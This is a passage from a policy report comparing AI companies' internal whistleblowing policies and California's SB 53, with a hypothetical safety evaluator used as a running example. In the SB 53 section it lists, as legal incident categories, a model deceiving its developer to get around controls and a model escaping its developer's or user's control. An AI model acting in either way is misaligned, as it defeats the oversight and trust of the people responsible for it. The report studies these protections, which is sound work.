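AIWI also quoted two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards to people who report financial wrongdoing. The whistleblower had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases and in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The difference suggests that reporting internally first is riskier, though the two groups of cases aren't really comparable.

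### What changed in February 2026

The February version gives a reporter more choice about who reads her report and gives Anthropic less freedom to drop it.

| | 4 December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default recipient | RSO | RSO |
| Alternative recipient | The president, if the report concerns the RSO | Another leader, whom the reporter chooses |
| First step | Decide whether an investigation is necessary | Investigate promptly |
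| Updates to the board | Periodic | Quarterly |
| Informal conversations | Not included | Included, but they trigger no investigation |
| Hotline provider | NAVEX | Redacted |

Under the December rules, a reporter could bypass the RSO only if her report was about him. She can now choose someone else even if it isn't. She might do so because she works closely with him or fears he would recognise her writing.

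The change to investigations is probably the most important one. Under the December policy, whoever received a report first had to decide whether an investigation was necessary, so one executive could end the matter by deciding it wasn't. Anthropic now promises to investigate promptly, but it doesn't define "promptly", so someone who reports a concern about a launch next week has no date by which anyone must act.

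Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, repeats the promise and adds that the company will document each report and its findings, and take proportionate corrective action if the report proves correct. Its quarterly updates to the board will cover reports "whether substantiated or not". This is a useful check because an executive who wrongly dismissed a report would still have to account for it to the board within about three months. But Anthropic doesn't specify who writes the updates or how much they contain, and the board would learn very little from a one-line entry written by the person who dismissed the report.

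The informal route is for staff who suspect a breach but aren't sure. Most people would rather ask a question than accuse a colleague, and the RSP is long enough that many questions will have innocent answers. But an employee may think she has reported something when she has only asked about it. Asking informally doesn't start an investigation, so the conversation probably doesn't appear in the board's quarterly update either. Someone who gets an unconvincing answer should therefore file a formal report and keep a note of whom she asked and when.

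The February version of the reporting policy is the latest one known. Anthropic's update log listed no newer version as of 26 May 2026. Version 3.4 of the RSP followed in July, but its change log doesn't mention reporting. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), a page from an automated tracker of company terms, lists a copy of Anthropic's RSP page dated 14 August. Anthropic published a Risk Report that day, which may fully explain the new date, but the company could also have changed the reporting policy.

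Outsiders may also learn of a revision late. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the RSP by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't promise this for the reporting policy. The December version remained the public one for at least three weeks after staff had received the new rules.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted both versions before publishing them. The redacted details include the names of alternative recipients and, in the February version, the name of the hotline provider.

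Without the recipients' names, an outsider can't judge how independent they are. A general counsel, a head of research and a head of sales would each have different reasons to want a launch to go ahead. Anthropic partly addresses this in the RSP by promising that at least one recipient will be an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. It may want to protect the recipients' privacy, which is a fair reason to omit their names but a weaker reason to omit their job titles.

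The provider's name matters because someone who knows it can look up how long the provider keeps messages, whether it logs network addresses, and what it would hand over to a client. In December, AIWI could identify the provider as NAVEX, a compliance software firm. The name is now redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still uses NAVEX. Anthropic might have redacted it for security, since an attacker who knew the provider could build a convincing fake reporting page. But if the company hasn't changed provider, anyone can still find the name in the earlier version.

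Current staff presumably have the full text, so the redactions mostly affect people outside the company, including former employees, who could use the reporting site in 2024 but may not have kept the link.

### Reports about the person who receives them

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a conflict of interest even when a complaint is not about his own behaviour. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, he approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, and decides how to interpret it. He also receives reports of breaches. In December 2025 the RSO was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders.

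Suppose an employee reports that Anthropic released a model without an analysis the RSP requires. The RSO may have approved the release. He may also have decided beforehand that this model didn't need the analysis, which he has the authority to do. He would then have to judge whether his own reading of the rules was wrong, which even a scrupulous person would find hard to do fairly.

There is still a case for making the RSO the default recipient. He knows the policy better than almost anyone, can get the relevant documents quickly, and has the power to fix a problem. He is probably the best person to tell about an accidental breach in a distant team.

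Choosing another leader is the main safeguard for other cases. In the RSP, Anthropic adds that when a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member. This clause doesn't appear in the change logs for versions 3.1 to 3.4, so it probably dates from version 3.0 in February. A board member is a better recipient than the president, who had that role in December, because the board can overrule management.

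The safeguard answers only part of the 2024 objection. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on the board, so sending a report to either of them would satisfy the clause. The chief executive and the RSO jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a report about a bad decision may concern both of them. But the RSP has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive, and an executive who doesn't work under the RSO could still work under the chief executive.

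It is also unclear when a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO". The RSO is responsible for implementing the whole policy, so almost any serious breach involves him to some extent. If the clause applies only when a report accuses him by name, it won't cover reports from people who don't know who approved a decision.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious alternative recipient for staff reports. The company describes the Trust as an independent body whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has the power to elect directors. It also receives every Risk Report and regular briefings on the company's models. The RSP doesn't list it as a recipient of staff reports or of the quarterly updates about them.

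### A scope that depends on the RSP

The channel accepts reports of one thing, noncompliance with the RSP. Whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP, it therefore also changes what staff can report.

In October 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days past the three-month limit in its first RSP. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one forced teams to rush. The change may well have been sensible, but it meant that an employee who noticed a four-month gap between evaluations would no longer have a breach to report.

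Version 3.0 made a much larger change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025), which was in force when the company published the reporting policy, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place without help from governments and other developers. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following those recommendations if others don't.

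The rules on biological weapons show the difference. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing protections to a wider set of uses. An employee who found that those protections fell well short of the recommendation couldn't report this as a breach if Anthropic had carried out its own plan and described the gap honestly.

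Suppose the engineer whose research lead stopped the biological tests halfway had worked at Anthropic in December 2025, when the company still had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the next capability threshold. She could have reported that the unfinished tests didn't support such a case.

Under version 3.4, she would do better to look at what Anthropic publishes. It must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, must document the evaluations of the models they cover and the results. She has a strong report if Anthropic presents the unfinished tests as complete, but probably none if it admits that they stopped early and explains why it launched the model anyway. She can still report that Anthropic wasn't candid about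 the tests, but it is much harder to report that they weren't good enough.

The same applies to the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one isn't a breach, but failing to disclose the miss in the next Risk Report would be.

The policy still includes some commitments about decisions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other developers already create, the board and the Trust must approve. An employee who knew that the company had ignored either rule could report it.

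Critics and defenders disagree about whether version 3.0 broke earlier promises. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it did, and that many people had relied on those promises in important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The research organisation GovAI took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but noting that the new reports still largely depend on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

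The reporting line could not have settled this dispute, because changing the RSP isn't a breach of it as long as the board approves the change after consulting the Trust. An employee who believed the company was abandoning its most important promise could have said so in a meeting or resigned, but she would have had no noncompliance to report.

In July 2026, Anthropic changed who can read its unredacted Risk Reports, which affects who can notice a breach. It used to share them with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says that as it grows, some information is too sensitive to share so widely. The company relies on readers of the unredacted reports to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer people may now be able to make that comparison.

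### Concerns that belong somewhere else

Anthropic has a broader Safety and Compliance policy for other concerns but does not appear to have published it. AIWI noted in December 2025 that the policies covering violations of law and other misconduct weren't yet public. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July (Anthropic, 2026), only briefly outlines three channels in its passage on whistleblowing: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous line for RSP breaches.

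The RSP leaves out some severe risks, which widens the gap. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic handles cyberattacks and harmful manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other laws. If Anthropic lacked a safeguard against cyberattacks, it could therefore breach a framework that the law requires without breaching the voluntary RSP.

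An employee who reports such a failure might have stronger legal protection than one who reports an RSP breach. But outsiders can read the internal procedure for reporting RSP breaches and not the one for reporting such failures, so they can't check whether the second procedure lets the employee choose a recipient, requires an investigation or sends anything to the board.

### Reports received and breaches made public

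Anthropic publishes many figures about its users but does not appear to publish a regular count of reports from its own staff. It disclosed in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), for example, that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The Transparency Hub's description of the three staff channels includes no figures, and the RSP doesn't require a count in the Risk Reports. AIWI knew only that Anthropic had informally shared some information about the channel's use in a review with METR, an outside evaluator.

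The board should be receiving the relevant numbers every quarter, so publishing an annual total would take little extra work.

Anthropic doesn't promise to announce breaches either. If it finds that a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" notify the public. No such public notice is known. That could mean that nobody has reported a serious breach, that the investigations found nothing, or that Anthropic found something and did not tell the public, which the RSP allows.

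Anthropic has disclosed shortfalls it says it found in its own review. Besides the late evaluations, it admitted in October 2024 that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Tests in one area also hadn't been designed to show the safety margin the first RSP called for. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It didn't say that any of them came to light through a staff report.

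Anthropic made a more serious disclosure in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had run 133 million contractor exchanges without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that it retroactively lowered its safety rating for chemical and biological risks.

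It isn't established that the gap broke the RSP, or that anyone reported it through the line. Under the RSP, Anthropic plans to maintain filters at least as robust as its original ones, so an employee who spotted the gap would have had good reason to report it. But when Anthropic's practices depart from what it described in a Risk Report, the RSP also allows it to track the change and disclose it in a later report. Anthropic could argue that the August report did that.

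The contractors might have noticed the models answering questions they should have refused. Anthropic promises a reporting process for "staff", and AIWI had already asked in December how far the channel extended beyond employees.

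## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and others: policies published in part or not at all

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only large developers that have published a dedicated policy for reporting safety concerns. Most of the others publish something shorter, such as a general code of conduct or a sentence in a safety framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no clear whistleblowing channel at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and DeepSeek, in evidence up to 3 June.

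A company that publishes a policy with little detail may have a much better one on its intranet. But job applicants, most former employees and the general public can read only the published version.

### What an engineer would want to know

Suppose the engineer whose research lead stopped the biological tests halfway learns that someone has changed "inconclusive" to "low risk" in the draft risk assessment. She thinks the change is wrong but can't prove that anyone acted in bad faith. Before reporting it, she would want to know whether the channel covers such a concern, who will receive her report and when she can expect an answer.

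OpenAI and Anthropic give her no date for a safety concern, and the other developers' public texts tell her less still.

| Developer | Does the text cover her concern? | Who receives it? | When is an answer due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Probably, if the change broke a Google policy | A manager, HR, an ethics team or a helpline | No date |
| Meta | Probably, if the change broke Meta's Code or policies | A manager, Legal, compliance, Internal Audit or a hotline | "Promptly" |
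| xAI | Only if it is an imminent threat to public safety | Unnamed government agencies | No date |
| Microsoft | Yes, if it concerns the frontier framework | The company's existing channels | No date in the framework |
| Mistral | Unknown, because the policy isn't public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Only if the change broke the law or company rules | The Compliance Officer | No date found |
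| Z.ai | No text found | No text found | No text found |
| DeepSeek | No text found | No text found | No text found |

Coverage is the hardest of the three to judge because most of these texts are about violations, and a badly judged risk assessment may not violate anything. In its 2025 company survey, the Future of Life Institute listed credible safety concerns that "may not violate specific policies" as a separate category, and the engineer's concern could easily fall into it.

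### Google and Google DeepMind

The Google Code of Conduct that was online in July 2026 dates from 17 January 2024. Under it, staff can take a concern to their manager, HR or the Ethics & Business Integrity team. They can also report a suspected violation of the Code "or any other Google policy" through a helpline that Google shares with its parent company, Alphabet. If they believe someone has broken the law, they can always go to a government agency. Google prohibits retaliation against any worker who reports a possible violation of the Code, its policies or the law.

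The Code doesn't mention the safety of AI models, partly because it is four months older than the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework. The engineer's best argument would be that the framework is a Google policy, so she can report a breach of it through the helpline and Google may not punish her for doing so. That reading is sensible, but neither document confirms it. The Code also encourages staff to speak up whenever they feel that users "aren't being well-served", which covers much more than violations, but the ban on retaliation applies only to reports of possible violations.

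She would then need to identify a breach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, states that the company assesses each new frontier model for critical capabilities before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases. If someone had skipped that assessment, she would have a strong report. It would be much harder to show that softening the assessment's conclusion was a breach, because Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and leaves the final decision on the remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name.

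Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April, added a three-sentence section on governance. The section mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" but doesn't explain whether a researcher can start an escalation or only the reviewers can. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the section "thin", which is fair. The company also promises to assess its own adherence to the framework at least once a year. Reports from staff would be obvious evidence for that assessment, but the passage doesn't mention them.

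On the helpline's public page, Alphabet welcomes reports from employees, temps, vendors, contractors and interns. It describes retaliation more specifically there than Google does in the Code, including dismissal, demotion and leaving someone out of opportunities such as client meetings. Staff can report anonymously, but Alphabet warns that it then has no way to contact them, so they must check back in case it has questions.

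Alphabet doesn't name the people who read helpline reports. Staff have one route past management. If they have a misconduct concern about Google's chief executive, one of the chief executive's direct reports or a senior vice president, they may also notify the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board, but only by post. This would help the engineer if someone that senior had ordered the change, but she would have to call it misconduct, and she may know only that the assessment is wrong.

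Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* tells employees of subsidiaries to follow their employer's own code. The Future of Life Institute treats Google's code as the one that applies to Google DeepMind. Both codes direct employees to the same helpline.

Neither Google's Code nor the helpline page sets a deadline. Google described its investigation timeframes to the institute in the 2025 survey, so its unpublished policy probably contains some.

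The Code is built around violations, so an employee who thinks a lawful contract is dangerous or wrong would struggle to raise the concern under it. A British case involves this kind of objection. According to the Future of Life Institute, an AI engineer of Palestinian heritage has told an employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for expressing opinions.

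### Meta

Meta (2026) gives staff more routes in the 11 February edition of its Code of Conduct. They can go to any manager, the legal or compliance teams, Employee Relations, Internal Audit or SpeakUp, a reporting system whose web address and telephone number appear in the Code. Meta tells them they don't need all the details before they speak up. The Code applies to contractors and vendors' workers as well as employees, but its definition of "Meta Personnel" doesn't include people who have left.

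Meta refers readers to its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy for more on anonymous reporting but provides no public link to it. The Future of Life Institute could not retrieve the policy in 2025.

The policy is at least seven years old, since Facebook (2019), as Meta was then called, named it in a statement on slavery and human trafficking. Another old Facebook statement, which WikiRate quotes, describes the policy as "publicly available", so either the company has since stopped publishing it or the statement was wrong. Meta still publishes its internal harassment policy in full, so it evidently has no general objection to releasing this kind of document.

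The missing text matters because of a small change in the Code. In an earlier edition, Meta told staff that they could raise concerns anonymously through SpeakUp. In the 2026 edition, it tells them that they can do so "in many cases". There may be an innocent reason, such as differences between national laws, but readers of the Code can't tell which cases are excluded. An engineer who is one of six people who know about the unfinished tests would want to know whether she could report anonymously before she opened the form.

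Meta's ban on retaliation, like Google's, covers good-faith reports of possible violations of the law, the Code or company policies. The engineer would have a slightly better argument at Meta, because the Code tells staff to make decisions informed by the company's formal "Risk Review process". If someone ignored the results of a review and rewrote its conclusion, the engineer could say this broke the Code. But Meta describes that process mainly in connection with privacy and user data. The Code's passage on building AI responsibly consists of broad aims and doesn't mention Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among twelve published safety policies.

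Meta promises to take concerns seriously and deal with them "promptly and as confidentially as possible". It also promises to act when it learns of a potential violation, but says only that this "often" includes an investigation, so it can choose not to open one. If it does investigate, staff must take part when asked, answer fully and keep the matter confidential when told to. The confidentiality duty could stop the engineer from asking a colleague in another team whether the new wording was defensible.

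Meta also tells employees that its rules are not meant to stop them from giving a government agency documents about a possible legal violation, even if they haven't told the company. This is useful, but it doesn't help someone who is worried about conduct that is legal. Meta is much stricter about leaks, telling staff that its usual assumption of good intent doesn't apply and that sharing confidential information breaks their obligations even if they do it by accident or in good faith.

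Former employees who criticize Meta publicly may also face legal action. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir about her time there. Meta argued that she violated a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling now forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable as written but thinks that enforcing such agreements undermines it. The case is weak evidence of how Meta would treat an internal report about a model, because it concerns public disclosure by someone who had already left. It does suggest that an engineer might face similar action if she left and wrote about a concern that Meta had not addressed internally.

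### xAI and Microsoft

xAI's public statement on the subject is a single line. The company says that its employees have whistleblower protections that let them "raise concerns to relevant government agencies regarding imminent threats to public safety", as the Future of Life Institute quotes it.

xAI's statement is about external reporting, so it doesn't tell the engineer whom to approach inside the company. It is also limited to imminent harm. A toned-down risk assessment might lead to harm later, perhaps months after release, and few people would call that imminent. She would have to work out for herself which agencies are relevant. It is also unclear whether xAI is promising its own protection or describing existing law. If it is only describing the law, the statement adds nothing to her rights.

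xAI told the institute in 2025 that it had more than this, including a person responsible for whistleblowing and a ban on retaliation. It did not return the 2026 survey, so outsiders can't tell whether those arrangements are still in place. The Future of Life Institute also found that no procedure in xAI's safety framework connects a crossed risk threshold to a decision about deployment. Even with a good internal channel, the engineer would therefore find it hard to point to a rule that the launch had broken.

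In July 2025, anonymous xAI insiders leaked documents to Business Insider about "Project Skippy", in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its chatbot, Grok. The insiders were worried about how xAI might use their likenesses. xAI's statement on imminent threats doesn't cover that worry, but the leak doesn't prove that they had no other way to raise it.

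Microsoft also relies on one sentence, but a more useful one. In its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft extends its existing channels for reporting concerns to the framework itself. The engineer could report that the assessment fell short of the framework and be fairly sure that her report was in scope, without having to argue, as she would at Google or Meta, that a safety framework counts as company policy.

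She can't tell from the sentence who would judge a technical complaint about biological testing, or how soon. The framework also gives her little help finding an expert who had no part in the assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Microsoft only partial credit for a dedicated risk executive, because the company mentions a related role without describing it in detail.

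Google DeepMind and Meta could copy Microsoft's sentence with little effort. Readers would then know whether staff can report a breach of their company's framework, even if both companies kept the rest of their policies private.

### Mistral, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek

*AI Companies*, a web page from AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, lists the French developer Mistral as having disclosed that it has an internal policy but not the text. The page is out of date, since it still lists Anthropic's policy as unpublished. But the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral no credit for AI-specific whistleblowing provisions in 2026, so the company probably hadn't published its policy by June.

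Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, publishes a general Code of Ethics. The Future of Life Institute links to a copy filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014. Employees should report violations of the law, the Code or related company policies to the Compliance Officer, and Alibaba promises not to retaliate. The Code also refers to separate whistleblower rules, which Alibaba may update. An employee with a safety concern would have trouble naming a violation because Alibaba has no published safety framework.

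The institute's 2026 edition is less careful about Alibaba than its 2025 one. It says, in identical words for Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, that there is no clear whistleblowing channel, "even absent reported incidents". But Alibaba has the Compliance Officer route, and the same edition describes an incident there. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, and three months later it fired her too, accusing her of spreading false information. It also dismissed ten employees who had publicised the matter internally. The accusation had nothing to do with AI, but the case should count for more than the promise in the Code, because it is a documented failure of the internal route and the person who complained lost her job.

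Reviewers have found no reporting policy from Z.ai or DeepSeek. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in the institute's 2025 survey. It returned the 2026 survey, but the institute still saw no clear channel. DeepSeek did not return the 2026 survey. Either company could have unpublished internal rules, so these findings don't show that their staff have no channel. But neither company has published a safety framework, so even with a well-run channel, the engineer would have no public standard to hold her employer to.

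### Reasons for not publishing

The Future of Life Institute noted in late 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not explained why they don't publish their policies in full, and none of the three appears to have done so since.

Protecting trade secrets would be a poor reason to withhold whistleblowing policies. AIWI points out that these policies consist of procedures and legal guarantees, which give competitors nothing to copy. It lists companies in other industries that publish theirs, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro.

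Legal caution is a more plausible explanation. A dismissed employee can more easily quote a detailed public promise in court, so a lawyer might reasonably prefer a short code with general wording. But a company would find this reason uncomfortable to give in public, because it amounts to saying that the company wants its promise to be hard to enforce.

The companies could also answer that the people who need the policy already have it. Google, for example, shares some information about complaints with its staff but not with the public. It noted in *An update on our workplace commitments* that it had published its fifth annual summary of misconduct investigations internally. This is a fair answer for current employees, provided they know where to find the policy and feel safe looking for it.

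AIWI reports that a large share of the current and former insiders it spoke to did not know of or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey said it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures directly. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't report how many people it interviewed, and it is campaigning for companies to publish their policies, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. But publication would be a simple fix, because employees could read the policy at home, on their own computers, before anyone at work knew they were thinking of using it.

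## California's SB 53 and the proposed federal law

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws. It turned some of AI companies' voluntary promises to their staff into legal duties. One part of the law requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Another part, in the state's Labor Code, protects certain employees who report a danger or a breach. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text.

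SB 53 gives strong protection to a small group of people. Most of their colleagues have to rely on older law, which covers fewer kinds of concern.

### Which developers and which employees

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

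SB 53 bars every frontier developer from retaliating against covered employees and requires it to tell them about their rights. Only large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and publish and follow a safety framework. Because the law defines "large" partly by revenue, a start-up with little revenue could train a very big model without having to give its staff an anonymous channel.

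A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
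- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

SB 53's definition clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities and excludes a payroll clerk. It is less clear whether it includes an engineer who maintains the computers that run the tests, or a manager who schedules launches, because the law doesn't explain what "responsible" means and courts have had less than a year to interpret it. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

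An early draft of SB 53 protected more people. LawAI described it as covering both employees and contractors at frontier companies. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong for safety staff, who gained real rights, but it is a reasonable warning for everyone else. Other changes to the draft helped employees. The casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, and staff can now report any breach of the transparency rules, whereas the draft covered only misleading statements.

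### What they may report, and to whom

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the transparency part of the law.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

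This definition leaves out some serious dangers. LawAI gave the example of a model that provides terrorists with extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives. That wouldn't have met the draft's definition, and it doesn't appear to meet the final one. A model that helps a person plan and direct a devastating cyberattack may not qualify either, because a human is overseeing the attack.

A breach of the transparency rules is often easier to show. A large developer must follow its own published framework on catastrophic risk. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk or its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death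 or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

These rules partly solve the problem that a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law. At a large developer, a breach of the published framework is now a breach of state law, and an employee can report it without showing that 50 people might die. This applies only to the framework the company uses to comply with SB 53. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for this, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy alone might not violate state law.

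Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a concern to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The law doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist.

The Office of Emergency Services is also missing from the list, even though it accepts incident reports from the public. An employee who reported to it would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the older law on reporting legal violations, so the Attorney General is the safer choice.

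SB 53 also prohibits developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent these disclosures. LawAI had warned that companies could otherwise use broad nondisclosure agreements to neutralise a whistleblower law.

### The channel a large developer must provide

Large developers must have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report the same two kinds of concern anonymously. An employee can use it as long as she believes in good faith that her information points to a danger or a breach.

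Under SB 53, the company must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, covering the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. In practice, this requires a channel through which the company can reply to anonymous reporters. The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. This makes it harder for one executive to suppress a report, but it is too slow to help with a launch that is nine days away.

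If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, but the exception doesn't expressly forbid it from doing so. The exception also applies only if the employee makes such an accusation, so it may not help an employee who knows that someone skipped a test but not who approved it.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can keep a notice posted in its workplaces, give new staff an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it.

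### If the company retaliates

Proving why a company dismissed someone is difficult, and SB 53 puts much of that burden on the employer. The employee must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the action against her, though not necessarily the only or main one. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons without her report.

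Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator for poor performance two months after she reports a skipped test. Her manager's criticism of her work would help the company if it was written before the report, but not if it first appeared in a review the week after.

A whistleblower can also ask a court for a temporary order, for example to keep her in her job while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal by the company doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her reasonable legal fees.

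SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that break its transparency rules, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. It sets no such penalty for failing to provide the internal channel or the notice of rights.

### A safety evaluator and a product engineer

The engineer whose research lead stopped the biological tests halfway is an example of a covered employee, because her job is to assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In this example, she works for a large frontier developer, and the framework it published under SB 53 requires the full tests before launch.

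She could report that the model is dangerous. The company would probably reply that half a test doesn't give her reasonable cause to believe this, and a court might agree. She has a stronger case if she reports that the company broke its framework, since she knows that the framework required the tests and that they stopped. If the company then publishes a summary that presents the tests as complete, she has a second breach to report. SB 53 would protect her if she told her manager or the Attorney General.

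A product engineer at the same company who works on a tool for summarising job applications might find that it describes applicants with foreign-sounding names less favourably. SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she reported this, because managing critical safety incidents isn't part of her job and biased summaries aren't a catastrophic risk, however many applicants they harm.

Section 1102.5 may still protect her if she has good reason to think the tool breaks a discrimination law. If the summaries are unfair but lawful, her only protection is her employer's promise not to retaliate. OpenAI, for instance, makes that promise in its company policy and accepts reports of slanted outputs as AI Safety Concerns.

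The product engineer's position would be worse if she found the model giving expert help with a pathogen. SB 53 covers that kind of danger, but it wouldn't cover her as an employee. She could still use section 1102.5 to report that the company had broken the transparency rules, because SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees it doesn't cover. But neither statute would protect her for reporting a danger that involved no violation of the law.

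| | Catastrophic danger, no law broken | Breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Biased outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | SB 53 | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5, if they break a law |
| Product engineer | Neither | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5, if they break a law |

It makes some sense to give the strongest rights to the people who understand the risks best. But a developer decides who is responsible for what, so its job descriptions may affect who has legal protection.

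### OpenAI's policy compared with the law

AIWI checked OpenAI's January 2026 policy against SB 53. It found that the policy met the core requirements, with an anonymous channel, a ban on retaliation and a right to report outside the company. It also listed four duties that OpenAI doesn't explicitly commit to in the policy.

The first is the monthly update. OpenAI promises a 30-day update only for misconduct reports. A report about a dangerous model, the kind of case SB 53 was written for, would probably be handled on the safety track, where the employee is not promised that update.

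The second omission is quarterly reporting to officers and directors. OpenAI promises no regular report, only that it may notify the board's Audit Committee.

AIWI describes the third as an annual notice of rights that must be "displayed at all times", but the law lets a company choose between a permanent display and a yearly written notice. Either could exist without being mentioned in the policy.

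The last item on AIWI's list is a separate escalation process for complaints about senior leaders. SB 53 doesn't quite require one, since it only excuses the company from sharing a report with an officer or director accused in it. A separate process would be a good idea, but it is hard to say that OpenAI's policy misses a legal commitment by leaving it out.

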